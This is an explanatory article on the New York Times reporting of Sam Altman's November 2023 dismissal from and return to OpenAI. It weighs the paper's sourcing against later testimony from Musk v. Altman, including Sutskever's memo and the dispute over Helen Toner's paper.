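# New York Times reporting on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

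## Sam Altman's dismissal and return, as the Times reported them

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company announced his return the following Tuesday night. The directors gave one short public reason for the dismissal and would not add to it, so most of what outsiders learned over the next months came from journalists. Much of it came from a small group of reporters at The New York Times, who relied mostly on unnamed sources. Several participants have since testified under oath, and their testimony provides a check on the paper's reporting.

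### OpenAI's board in 2023

Altman, Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would build AI for the benefit of humanity. Within a few years they found that computing cost far more than private donors would give. After Musk left in 2018, the remaining leaders set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Microsoft put in $1 billion at the start and had committed $13 billion by late 2023, according to Mickle, Metz and colleagues (2023) in *Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. That article, called the December reconstruction below, is the Times's fullest account of the crisis, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted it.

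The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) quotes the company's website on each director's duty, which was to "humanity, not OpenAI investors". Microsoft, the biggest investor, had no board seat.

Three of the nine directors left during 2023: Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft director; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. The remaining six could not agree on successors, even after vetting four candidates for one of the seats. Altman, Sutskever (the chief scientist) and Greg Brockman (the president, who chaired the board) worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Helen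 Toner, a director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director without warning. With three seats empty, Sutskever and the independent directors had the four votes needed for a majority.

In its statement of 17 November, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in him as leader. The blog post *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) quotes the statement, which gives no example of what Altman had said or held back. The board also announced that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but remain an employee, and he resigned that day.

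### The articles and the reporters

The main Times articles on the crisis and its aftermath were these:

- 18 November 2023: *The Fear and Tension That Led to Sam Altman's Ouster at OpenAI*, by Cade Metz
- 19 November, with revisions for more than a week: *What Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence?*, by John Koblin, Kevin Granville and Jason Karaian
- 21 November: *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, by Metz, Tripp Mickle and Mike Isaac
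- 3 December: *Ego, Fear and Money*, on the older rivalries behind the AI companies, by Metz, Karen Weise, Nico Grant and Isaac
- 9 December: the December reconstruction, by Mickle, Metz, Isaac and Weise
- 28 February 2024: *Inquiry Into Ouster of OpenAI's Chief Executive Nears End*, by Isaac and Metz
- 7 March 2024: *Key OpenAI Executive Played a Pivotal Role in Sam Altman's Ouster*, by Isaac, Mickle and Metz

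Metz, Mickle and Isaac were the main reporters. Weise joined them for both December articles, and for the second she reported from Seattle, near Microsoft's headquarters, while the other three were in San Francisco. The explainer that began on 19 November credits six colleagues at the end with contributing reporting, including Weise and the technology columnist Kevin Roose. Erin Griffith, who covers start-ups for the paper, is not named in that credit or in any of the bylines above.

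### The running explainer

Koblin, Granville and Karaian (2023) wrote *What Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence?* to explain the crisis to general readers while it was still unfolding. News Sniffer, a website that stores successive versions of news pages, logged 17 changes to the article.

The New York Times first published *What Just Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) as Monday 20 November began, when Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft. The article attributed his dismissal partly to a dispute with "a fellow founder", Sutskever, who feared the technology's dangers and thought Altman was neglecting them. It also described a "split" among AI people over whether the technology was important or dangerous. Within about an hour, a revised version changed "founder" to "colleague" and "split" to "debate". It also added a new statement from Emmett Shear,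 a former head of the streaming site Twitch, whom the board had named interim chief executive the night before. Shear wrote that he had checked with the directors and that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Another revision did little more than correct "research times" to "research team".

Later on Monday, The New York Times added that more than 550 of OpenAI's 700 employees had said in a letter that they might leave for Microsoft, according to three people who had seen the letter. By then, the Times had shortened the rest of the article, dropping a comparison with Steve Jobs's exit from Apple and a line about Sutskever's standing in the company. Once Altman was back, the Times rewrote the opening around his return. It also changed the Monday statement that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, "had hired" Altman to say that he "intended to hire"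 him.

A week after Altman's return, The New York Times was still explaining the dismissal first by Sutskever's alarm over AI risk. The rewritten page had dropped Shear's denial and a quotation from an OpenAI memo that blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" toward the board, both of which pointed away from that explanation. The editors were probably making room for material on the new directors, but people who read the page late in the week had less reason to doubt the safety explanation than those who read it on Monday.

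### The December reconstruction

Mickle and colleagues interviewed more than 25 people with knowledge of the events. They named few of them, and two of those they did name, the investor Paul Graham and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng, commented from outside the board. For contentious claims, the reporters usually gave a count of sources ("two people with knowledge of the matter") and printed denials from Sutskever's lawyer and an OpenAI spokesperson. They attributed scenes less carefully. Their description of the directors' vote has no attribution, though it presumably originated with one of the four people who voted.

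According to Mickle and colleagues, Sutskever and the independent directors had been talking privately about Altman for months. On the afternoon of Thursday 16 November they joined a video call from Washington, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area and voted, one by one, to remove him. It took 15 minutes. They moved fast and told almost nobody because they expected Altman to rally his contacts if he heard of the plan. OpenAI's outside lawyer advised them to limit what they said in public afterwards.

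At about noon the next day Altman, in Las Vegas for a Formula One race, logged in to what he thought was a meeting with Sutskever, but all four were there. When he asked, "How can I help?", they asked him to support an interim chief executive, and he agreed. The interim chief was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who phoned her counterpart at Microsoft minutes before the announcement. Nadella left a meeting to call her, but she had no reasons to give him. He then asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said no and spoke only in general terms.

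That afternoon the directors dialed in to a conference room where about 15 OpenAI executives had gathered. They said that Altman had lied to the board, a stronger charge than any in the public statement, and that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. One employee shouted that it was a coup. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of failing in their legal duty, saying, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner replied, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." The executives said they would all leave unless the board resigned that night.

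Toner's reply became notorious. The New York Times had already reported it on 21 November as a paraphrase, citing three people who were on the call. In that version, Toner said that the board's mission was to ensure that OpenAI creates AI that "benefits all of humanity", and that the company's destruction could be consistent with this. The reporters added that the board thought OpenAI would be stronger without Altman. In December the Times put the remark in quotation marks and left out the sentences around it. Mickle and colleagues attributed Kwon's half of the exchange to two people "with knowledge of the meeting", who may not have been in it, and gave no separate source for Toner's half. The remark means the same in both versions, but the quotation marks imply exact words from a heated call three weeks earlier, and the remark alone sounds more like indifference to OpenAI's survival than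 the paraphrase did.

On Saturday morning D'Angelo and McCauley called Altman and asked him to help stabilize the company. Customers were thinking of leaving, and Google was trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. More than two dozen supporters spent the day at Altman's house in San Francisco, pressing the board to reinstate him. Murati joined them and told the directors that she could not stay on as interim chief executive. Altman posted on X that he loved OpenAI's employees, and dozens of them replied with colored hearts. The directors began to consider taking him back if new board members could restrain him. They favored Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, who was acceptable to both sides and helped them negotiate. They also looked for another interim chief in case the talks failed. Nadella, by then satisfied that there had been no malfeasance, offered Altman a place at Microsoft.

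This offer changed the bargaining, since Altman could now walk away and take OpenAI's staff with him. On Sunday he and his allies told the directors to resign by 10 a.m. or see everyone leave. The deadline passed, and the two sides spent the day arguing over who should join a new board, whether Altman should sit on it, and whether a law firm should review his leadership. In the evening the directors named Shear interim chief executive instead of reinstating Altman. Only about a dozen employees came to the meeting Shear called that night, and others posted middle-finger emojis on the company's messaging system. Just before midnight Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new lab.

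Mickle and colleagues wrote that by Monday morning more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed the letter to the board. ABC13 reported nearly 600 signatures, and OPB's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023) gives 702 of 770. People kept signing during the day, which would explain most of the difference. OPB wrote that the employees had "committed to leaving" unless Altman returned, but in the copy of the letter that ABC News obtained, they wrote that they "may choose to resign". The December wording, "might follow Altman", is the accurate one. The directors could not tell how many employees would leave, and Mickle and colleagues concluded that the directors had little choice but to negotiate.

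D'Angelo and Altman broke the deadlock on Tuesday, when D'Angelo proposed Lawrence Summers, the Harvard economist and former Treasury secretary, for the board and Altman liked the idea. Summers took calls from D'Angelo, Altman, Nadella and others, and said he wanted to be sure he could act as a broker. The New York Times' *How Altman returned to OpenAI* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said Summers appealed to the directors because they thought he was independent and experienced enough to stand up to Altman. One person said nobody wanted the chaos to continue into Thanksgiving, which fell that Thursday.

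With Summers on the board, Altman gave up his demand for a seat and agreed to an independent investigation. He returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, Taylor and Summers joined D'Angelo on it, and Microsoft was to have a nonvoting observer. The Times reported the deal on Wednesday 22 November.

Mickle and colleagues took the outcome as proof that Silicon Valley's elite and big corporate interests have the upper hand over AI. Altman's return under pressure from staff and investors supports that reading. The terms of his return support it less, because he had no board seat, faced an inquiry, and answered to a board that still included one of the four people who had dismissed him.

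### When Altman began to fight back

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected soon after publication that the December reconstruction gives two incompatible accounts of Altman's first day out of office. Near the top, Mickle and colleagues wrote, "Within hours, Altman changed his mind and declared war on OpenAI's board." Further down, others seem to do the fighting. Altman considers founding a new company, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and the investor Ron Conway have to persuade him to resist. Mowshowitz believed the first account and suspected that Altman's camp had shaped the second. He also considered the promise to support an interim chief a clear case of Altman telling the board something untrue.

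The two passages agree on timing better than he allowed. The Times puts Altman's decision "to take back what he felt was his" after the executives confronted the board on Friday afternoon and before he woke at home on Saturday. Altman had lost his job at noon on Friday, so a decision that evening or night would still be "within hours", if only just. Chesky also advised Altman to "fight back at least a little more", which makes little sense unless Altman had already begun.

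Mowshowitz has a stronger case about who led. "Declared war" makes Altman the instigator, but the article describes no hostile act by him on the Friday. The gathering at his house comes on Saturday and the ultimatum on Sunday. The later passage, which portrays Altman as reluctant, draws on private talks with Chesky and Conway that only those men or people close to them could have described to a reporter. That is a reason to treat the passage with some care, but it falls well short of showing that anyone planted it. As for the broken promise, the reporters wrote that Altman "changed his mind", and their account doesn't settle whether he meant what he said at noon.

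### *Musk v. Altman*

Much of the later evidence on such questions comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused them of abandoning what he called a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit. He alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he wanted damages for OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control. The events of November 2023 came into the case because Musk said he was responding to the same deceptive conduct that the board had noticed when it dismissed Altman, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

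Lawyers therefore questioned people who had been directly involved. Some gave depositions, which are sworn testimony taken outside court, usually before a trial. Altman, Brockman, Nadella, Toner and McCauley all testified at the three-week trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Their finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Because the case failed on timing, neither the jury nor the judge decided why the board had dismissed Altman.

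## Ilya Sutskever's role and the first explanation of the dismissal

### The article of 18 November 2023

The day after the dismissal, the Times published its first full explanation, written by Cade Metz. The News International's *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI* (2023) reproduces the article at length. In Metz's account, Sutskever led the four directors who removed Altman, and he read Altman the news from a script. Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking told Metz that he increasingly saw OpenAI's technology as dangerous and thought Altman was paying too little attention to the risk. Two of them said he also objected to what he saw as his diminished role in the company.

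These sources described Sutskever's state of mind, but Metz himself connected it to the vote. He wrote, without citing anyone, that a "conflict between fast growth and A.I. safety" came into focus with the dismissal, and that the vote showed the reach of "a philosophical movement devoted to the fear of A.I." The movement was effective altruism, whose followers try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of them prioritize catastrophic risks from AI. Metz wrote that McCauley and Toner had ties to the movement and to the overlapping Rationalist community, and that Sutskever was "increasingly aligned with those beliefs". He made no such claim about D'Angelo, who cast the fourth vote.

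The same article contains evidence against this explanation. Metz quoted a message telling OpenAI's staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practice". Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* attributes the message to Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who went on to blame "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Lightcap was not a director, but Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, had asked the directors before he denied that the dismissal was over a "specific disagreement" about safety. He added that "their reasoning was completely different from that". Both men were trying to steady a company in crisis, so they had reason to play down any quarrel over safety. Shear's wording also leaves room for a more general worry. Still, his denial had a better basis than Metz's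 inference.

The best early support for the safety explanation came from Sutskever. According to Platformer, he suggested at a staff meeting that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Some employees took him to mean that Altman was pushing the technology too fast. But the remark nearly restates OpenAI's mission, and a director could have used it to defend almost any dismissal.

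Other journalists interpreted the events much as Metz did. De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) did so in the Washington Post on the same day, in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*. By 30 November the Columbia Journalism Review was presenting Toner and Sutskever as leading voices for caution whose side had lost. It also described a Reuters report that linked the dismissal to a research advance called Q*, which could apparently do basic math without outside help. Several sources later played that theory down. The directors said almost nothing in those weeks, and reporters had little information to challenge an explanation that fitted what was already widely known about Sutskever.

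### How the Times's account of Sutskever changed

Three days after Metz's article, the Times gave more space to doubts about Altman's honesty. Metz, Mickle and Isaac wrote on 21 November, without giving a source, that Sutskever thought Altman "was not always being honest when talking with the board". They still described Sutskever as deeply concerned that AI could destroy humanity. Citing a person involved, they also reported that he had joined other senior leaders in discussing whether to remove Toner from the board. Soon afterwards he "did the unexpected" and sided with the directors against Altman.

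The December reconstruction also reported that Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level in October, and that Sutskever "saw it as a slight". The reporters did not name the researcher, but Metz had identified him in November as Jakub Pachocki, who had helped oversee GPT-4 and became director of research. Pachocki resigned on the night of Altman's dismissal. According to two people with knowledge of the matter, Sutskever told several directors that he might quit, and they took this as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. Two people also said he believed Altman was bad-mouthing the board to OpenAI's executives.

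In March 2024 Isaac, Mickle and Metz reported that Sutskever had complained to directors that Altman behaved manipulatively. By then the Times was describing the dispute as mainly about how Altman treated people, and only secondarily about his attitude to AI risk.

### The Sutskever memo

Sutskever gave his account on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for *Musk v. Altman*. Much of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* concerns a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that Sutskever sent to the independent directors before the vote. On its first page, he wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. He testified that he had considered "termination" the appropriate action.

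Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid of a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The Times had correctly reported much the same reason for the directors' haste and secrecy in its December reconstruction.

Sutskever also sent the directors a similar memo about Brockman. The 52 pages cover only the memo on Altman. A magazine profile of Altman in April 2026 described more than one memo, which is probably why it put the material at about 70 pages.

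During the deposition, lawyers went through several sections of the Altman memo. One, "Pitting People Against Each Other", concerned the period when Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival Anthropic, still worked at OpenAI. Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair and faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. Another section alleged "subtle retaliation" against Mira Murati after she gave Altman feedback. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her information with the other people involved.

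One section, headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", did touch on safety. The DSB was the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's internal body for reviewing new models, and "Jason" was Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. The section concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Even here, Sutskever's complaint was that Altman had misreported a colleague's view. He conceded in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He would presumably have found out if the danger of releasing the model had been his main concern.

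The memo also mentions Pachocki's promotion, as "the Jakub story". Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever what Altman had lied about in this episode. He replied that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". So the Times was right that the episode mattered to him, though its sources described hurt pride where Sutskever alleged deceit. Both could easily be true, but a man who has just lost standing has some reason to blame deceit rather than admit to hurt pride.

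Sutskever's finances make the charges somewhat more credible. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI at the time of the trial, so damage to the company's leadership could cost him a great deal. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

### The lawyer's two denials

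In a December 2023 Times article, Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that Sutskever had threatened to quit "categorically false." In a March 2024 Times article, the lawyer used the same phrase about the claim that Sutskever had approached the board about Altman.

The trial did little to settle whether he threatened to quit. Reuters, AP and WIRED mention no such threat in their reports of his testimony, so the lawyer's account still conflicts with that of the Times's two sources. His anger over Pachocki makes a threat plausible. The two sides may also have been describing the same conversation, since the sources said only that he "might quit" and that the directors interpreted this as an ultimatum.

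The denial that Sutskever approached the board looks much weaker. In video testimony that the jury saw in May 2026, Toner said the starting point was Sutskever reaching out to discuss his serious concerns about Altman, according to courtroom notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) for The Verge. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported the same testimony for AP in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

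Sutskever's statement that the directors requested the memo is compatible with her account. He thought it was "most likely Adam D'Angelo" who asked, and he remembered being asked whether he had screenshots. He placed this request after several discussions with the independent directors, in which he had already told them what he thought of Altman. His statement explains why he wrote the memo but not who started the discussions.

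The lawyer's denial can still be true in a narrow sense. Sutskever did not submit the memo uninvited, and as a director he could talk privately to three colleagues without approaching "the board" as a body. Most readers in March 2024 would have understood the denial more broadly, and Toner's testimony contradicts that broader reading. She has an interest in the matter, since her version spreads responsibility for a dismissal that failed, but it fits well with what Sutskever said about his own intentions.

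### At least a year

Sutskever told Eddy that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible earlier. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of 2023 created that majority.

Metz and colleagues described Sutskever's move against Altman as unexpected. It may well have looked that way to their sources, but he had wanted it for a long time. Metz's original article traced the tension to ChatGPT's success over the previous year. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so if Sutskever's estimate is right, he was already thinking about removing Altman around then or earlier, before ChatGPT had had much success. The estimate is a round number from memory, so this timing is uncertain.

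The 21 November article was right about the talks on Toner's future. Sutskever testified that "at least at one point" he had supported removing her or asking her to leave. This was strange, because he would have lost a likely ally against Altman. Perhaps he did not yet know her views, since he said that he had not interacted with her often in 2023 before they talked about Altman's management.

Sutskever repeated much of this at the trial on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) says he spent a year collecting evidence. A fuller copy of the story says he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had prepared the memo at the board's request. CNN wrote that he had spent "months" gathering evidence. The deposition supports the claim that he considered the dismissal for a year, but collecting screenshots for the memo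 probably took much less time.

### Why Sutskever changed sides

On Monday 20 November, three days after reading Altman the statement, Sutskever signed the employees' letter against the board and posted that he deeply regretted his part in its actions. Metz and colleagues reported, citing two people familiar with the exchange, that Brockman's wife, Anna, had urged Sutskever to reverse course on Sunday, hours before he signed. The December reconstruction describes her in tears, tugging at his arm, while he "stood stone-faced". Sutskever had officiated at the Brockmans' wedding in 2019. The order of events encourages readers to think that her plea changed his mind, though neither article states this.

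Under oath, Sutskever gave a less personal reason for backing Altman's return. Ortutay and O'Brien reported his testimony that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. He said in the deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", and their anger surprised him. Most of them were threatening to leave unless Altman came back.

Merger talks with Anthropic may also have contributed to Sutskever's change of sides, though he did not give them as a reason. He testified that the remaining directors spoke with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

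Reporters disagree about what Sutskever was referring to when he testified about a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, wrote that Sutskever was describing the situation around the dismissal. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* applies the phrase to his later call for Altman's return. Observer's version is easier to believe, since Sutskever had waited a long time for the chance to dismiss Altman and had only days to keep the company together.

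Sutskever seems to regret the result more than the judgment behind it. At the trial, he stood by his criticism of Altman. He also said the board had rushed, lacked experience, and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED.

### Altman's sworn reply

Altman testified the next day. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, asked whether he always told the truth. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Altman answered, and he rejected the testimony that he was dishonest. According to a CNN report carried on Wang's page, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings" and called the events of November 2023 an "incredible betrayal".

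Altman also said that, on the call when he was fired, the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) notes for The Verge. He warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos. The December reconstruction, in which he offered to help, shows less protest, though he could have both objected and cooperated on the same call.

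Altman's answer about candor concerns his intentions, but a person can mislead colleagues without meaning to. The reports of his testimony don't include an answer from him on whether he told Sutskever and Pachocki different things. Molo's questioning did not help much, because he spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge wanted him to move on. Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman has been "forthright with me and the other board members". Taylor joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, so he could speak only about the period since then.

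### Fear, rivalry and distrust

Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman mostly because he distrusted him. He told the independent directors this before he wrote anything down, made it the first charge in the memo, and repeated it to a jury two and a half years later. The only reason the board gave publicly was consistent with this.

Fear of AI probably made the distrust matter more, because someone who expects a company to build a very dangerous technology will accept less dishonesty from its chief executive. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an Atlantic article, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, in which Sutskever tells three directors that Altman isn't "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". At the trial, Sutskever said the superalignment team, which he had helped lead, did OpenAI's most important work "for the long term"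 by studying the safety of future models. He also testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and Reuters reported that he included safe AGI among those goals.

Metz's article instead described a quarrel over speed. Sutskever did not complain that Altman was moving too fast in the parts of the memo that the lawyers discussed or in the reported testimony. The trial may understate that side of his thinking, though. Lopatto and Field wrote that when Musk's lawyers asked to raise concerns about AI safety, Judge Gonzalez Rogers warned them about contempt of court.

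Effective altruism explains very little of what Sutskever did. He had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement. He disapproved of an article in which Toner praised Anthropic, and he did not want Anthropic to take over OpenAI. Metz had better grounds for linking the movement to Toner and McCauley, but their ties to the movement do not explain a vote that Sutskever had wanted for a year.

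Sutskever had already been considering Altman's removal for most of a year when Altman promoted Pachocki in October 2023, so rivalry with Pachocki came too late to be the original reason he wanted it. The promotion gave Sutskever a new example for the memo and may have influenced when he spoke to the other directors, though the three empty seats on the board probably influenced the timing more.

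## The dispute over Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023, Altman fell out with Helen Toner over a research paper she had co-written. Metz, Mickle and Isaac described the dispute near the top of their 21 November article in The New York Times. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the article was the first reporting to offer "a glimmer of an explanation" for Altman's dismissal.

### *Decoding Intentions*

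Toner wrote *Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, and her employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published it. It examines how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. It recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions "for which the sender will pay a price" if they back down or fail to carry out a promise or threat. The price can be political, reputational or monetary. Observers learn little from a promise that carries no such price, because a company that intends to break it can make it just as easily.

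The authors drew four kinds of costly signal from earlier scholarship:

- Tying hands: making a public commitment, such as a promise to test AI models, before an audience that will notice if the sender abandons it
- Sunk costs: accepting a cost from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities
- Installment costs: committing to pay in the future, for example through continued verification of AI systems
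- Reducible costs: paying up front for something that can earn the money back over time, such as research into more interpretable models

"Decoding Intentions" applies these ideas in case studies of military AI, governments' promotion of AI that respects human rights and privacy, and companies' release of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The last case study uses OpenAI and Anthropic as its two examples. The executive summary mentions neither company.

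The OpenAI example is the "system card" for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks that the company published with it in March 2023. The authors thought that researchers had received the card well but that it had done less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview". Other customers already used the model it ran on, so OpenAI presumably saw no need for safety testing as detailed as GPT-4's. But ChatGPT's popularity alarmed competitors, and some tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google created a "green lane" for faster releases. The authors thought this looked very like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

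Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. The authors classed this as an installment cost. Anthropic had given up possible future revenue, which made its stated concern for safety more believable. They wrote that the company had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

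The comparison is a small part of a paper written mainly for policymakers. It is unflattering to OpenAI, but less so than some of the press coverage suggested. The phrase about corner-cutting mostly described how OpenAI's competitors responded to ChatGPT. Mickle and colleagues quoted it in December without that context, and their readers could easily have taken it as a charge against OpenAI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* goes further, referring to an accusation that OpenAI had "deliberately fueled the AI hype". Toner and her co-authors had treated the race as an unintended effect. Still, they had told policymakers that OpenAI's attempt to demonstrate its caution had not worked very well, and Toner sat on OpenAI's board.

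### Altman's email

A few weeks before his dismissal, Altman spoke to Toner about the paper and then described the conversation in an email to colleagues. Metz and his fellow reporters saw the email. Altman complained that the paper seemed to criticize OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach. He wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology.

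Toner defended the paper as an academic work on how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of those developing AI. Altman wrote that he and Toner did not seem to agree on how much harm the paper had done, and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

Altman had a point, since a journalist or regulator could quote one critical sentence from a director as easily as a whole chapter. The link to the federal investigation is weaker, because the paper's discussion of OpenAI was mostly about safety testing and competition. It mentioned data only briefly, in a list of others' criticisms of the company over copyright and the working conditions of data labelers.

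Like Altman, fellow director Ilya Sutskever objected to Toner's paper. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He remembered that she had praised Anthropic but not what she had criticized.

Metz and colleagues wrote in their second paragraph that Altman "made a move to push out" a director. Their support for this was thin, since they had only one source for the senior leaders' talks about removing Toner and did not place Altman in those talks. Sutskever has since testified under oath that he discussed Toner's departure "at least, with Sam", though he did not remember the specifics. Zeff reported in *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me,’* a WIRED newsletter, that Greg Brockman testified to supporting her removal but gave no reason. Some executives also worried at the time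 that the press would portray them as a group of effective altruists. Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy.

### Did Altman misquote McCauley?

A reader of the November article would probably have concluded that Altman had tried to punish a director for criticizing him. The reporters attributed doubts about Altman's honesty to Sutskever and did not connect them with Toner. Charles Duhigg made that connection in The New Yorker. NextDraft's *An Open(AI) Marriage* had recommended his article by 1 December, more than a week before the Times published its December reconstruction.

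Duhigg reported that Altman had approached directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When the directors discussed these conversations, some felt that he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. Duhigg's source, a person familiar with the board's discussions, accused Altman of playing directors off against one another. According to The Decoder, Altman's side called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and regarded the episode as a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate". His side thus conceded that he had tried to get a director off the board and disputed only whether he had been honest about it.

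Mickle and colleagues gave a more specific account in December. They wrote that Altman called Toner and told her the paper "could cause problems", a milder phrase than "dangerous", the word he used in his email. Toner offered to write an apology to the board, and he accepted. He later told executives by email that he had reprimanded her. He also called other directors and said that Tasha McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to "people with knowledge of the conversations". When directors asked McCauley about this, she said it was "absolutely false".

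An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations" and that the company looked forward to an independent review. The spokesperson did not say what Altman remembered, so readers could not tell whether he denied mentioning McCauley or thought he had reported her view correctly.

Altman's alleged statement that McCauley wanted Toner out would have mattered to other directors because removing a director took four votes. Altman could count on himself and Brockman, and for at least some of that time on Sutskever, so McCauley would have been the fourth. Toner's removal would therefore have seemed nearly settled, and resisting it pointless. Neither Duhigg nor the Times reporters make this calculation, and it holds only if Sutskever supported removal when the calls took place.

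Altman probably told at least one director something about McCauley that she did not believe she had said. She knew her own opinion best, and the directors who received the calls could check it with her. She might have criticized the paper in a way that Altman honestly mistook for a wish to see Toner go, and at the trial he said, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings", according to Lopatto and Field. But Duhigg's source described several directors who felt misrepresented, which one misheard conversation would not explain. The charge is weaker because most of the evidence for it seems to come from people close to the directors who fired Altman, and those directors needed an example of dishonesty and had been unable to offer one in public.

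### The empty seats

The November article also helps explain why removing one director would have mattered. Two people familiar with the board's deliberations told Metz and colleagues that the failure to agree on a new director had further divided Altman and Brockman from the other directors. The reporters did not say which side Sutskever took on the candidates. If he had reliably voted with the independent directors, they would have had four votes and could presumably have filled the seats themselves. The deadlock suggests that he did not, or that the directors wanted a consensus.

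Without Toner, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the board's five seats and, as long as Sutskever stayed with them, could presumably have chosen the new directors. That gave the independent directors good reason to worry about control of the board, even if Altman was thinking only about the damage from the paper when he made his calls.

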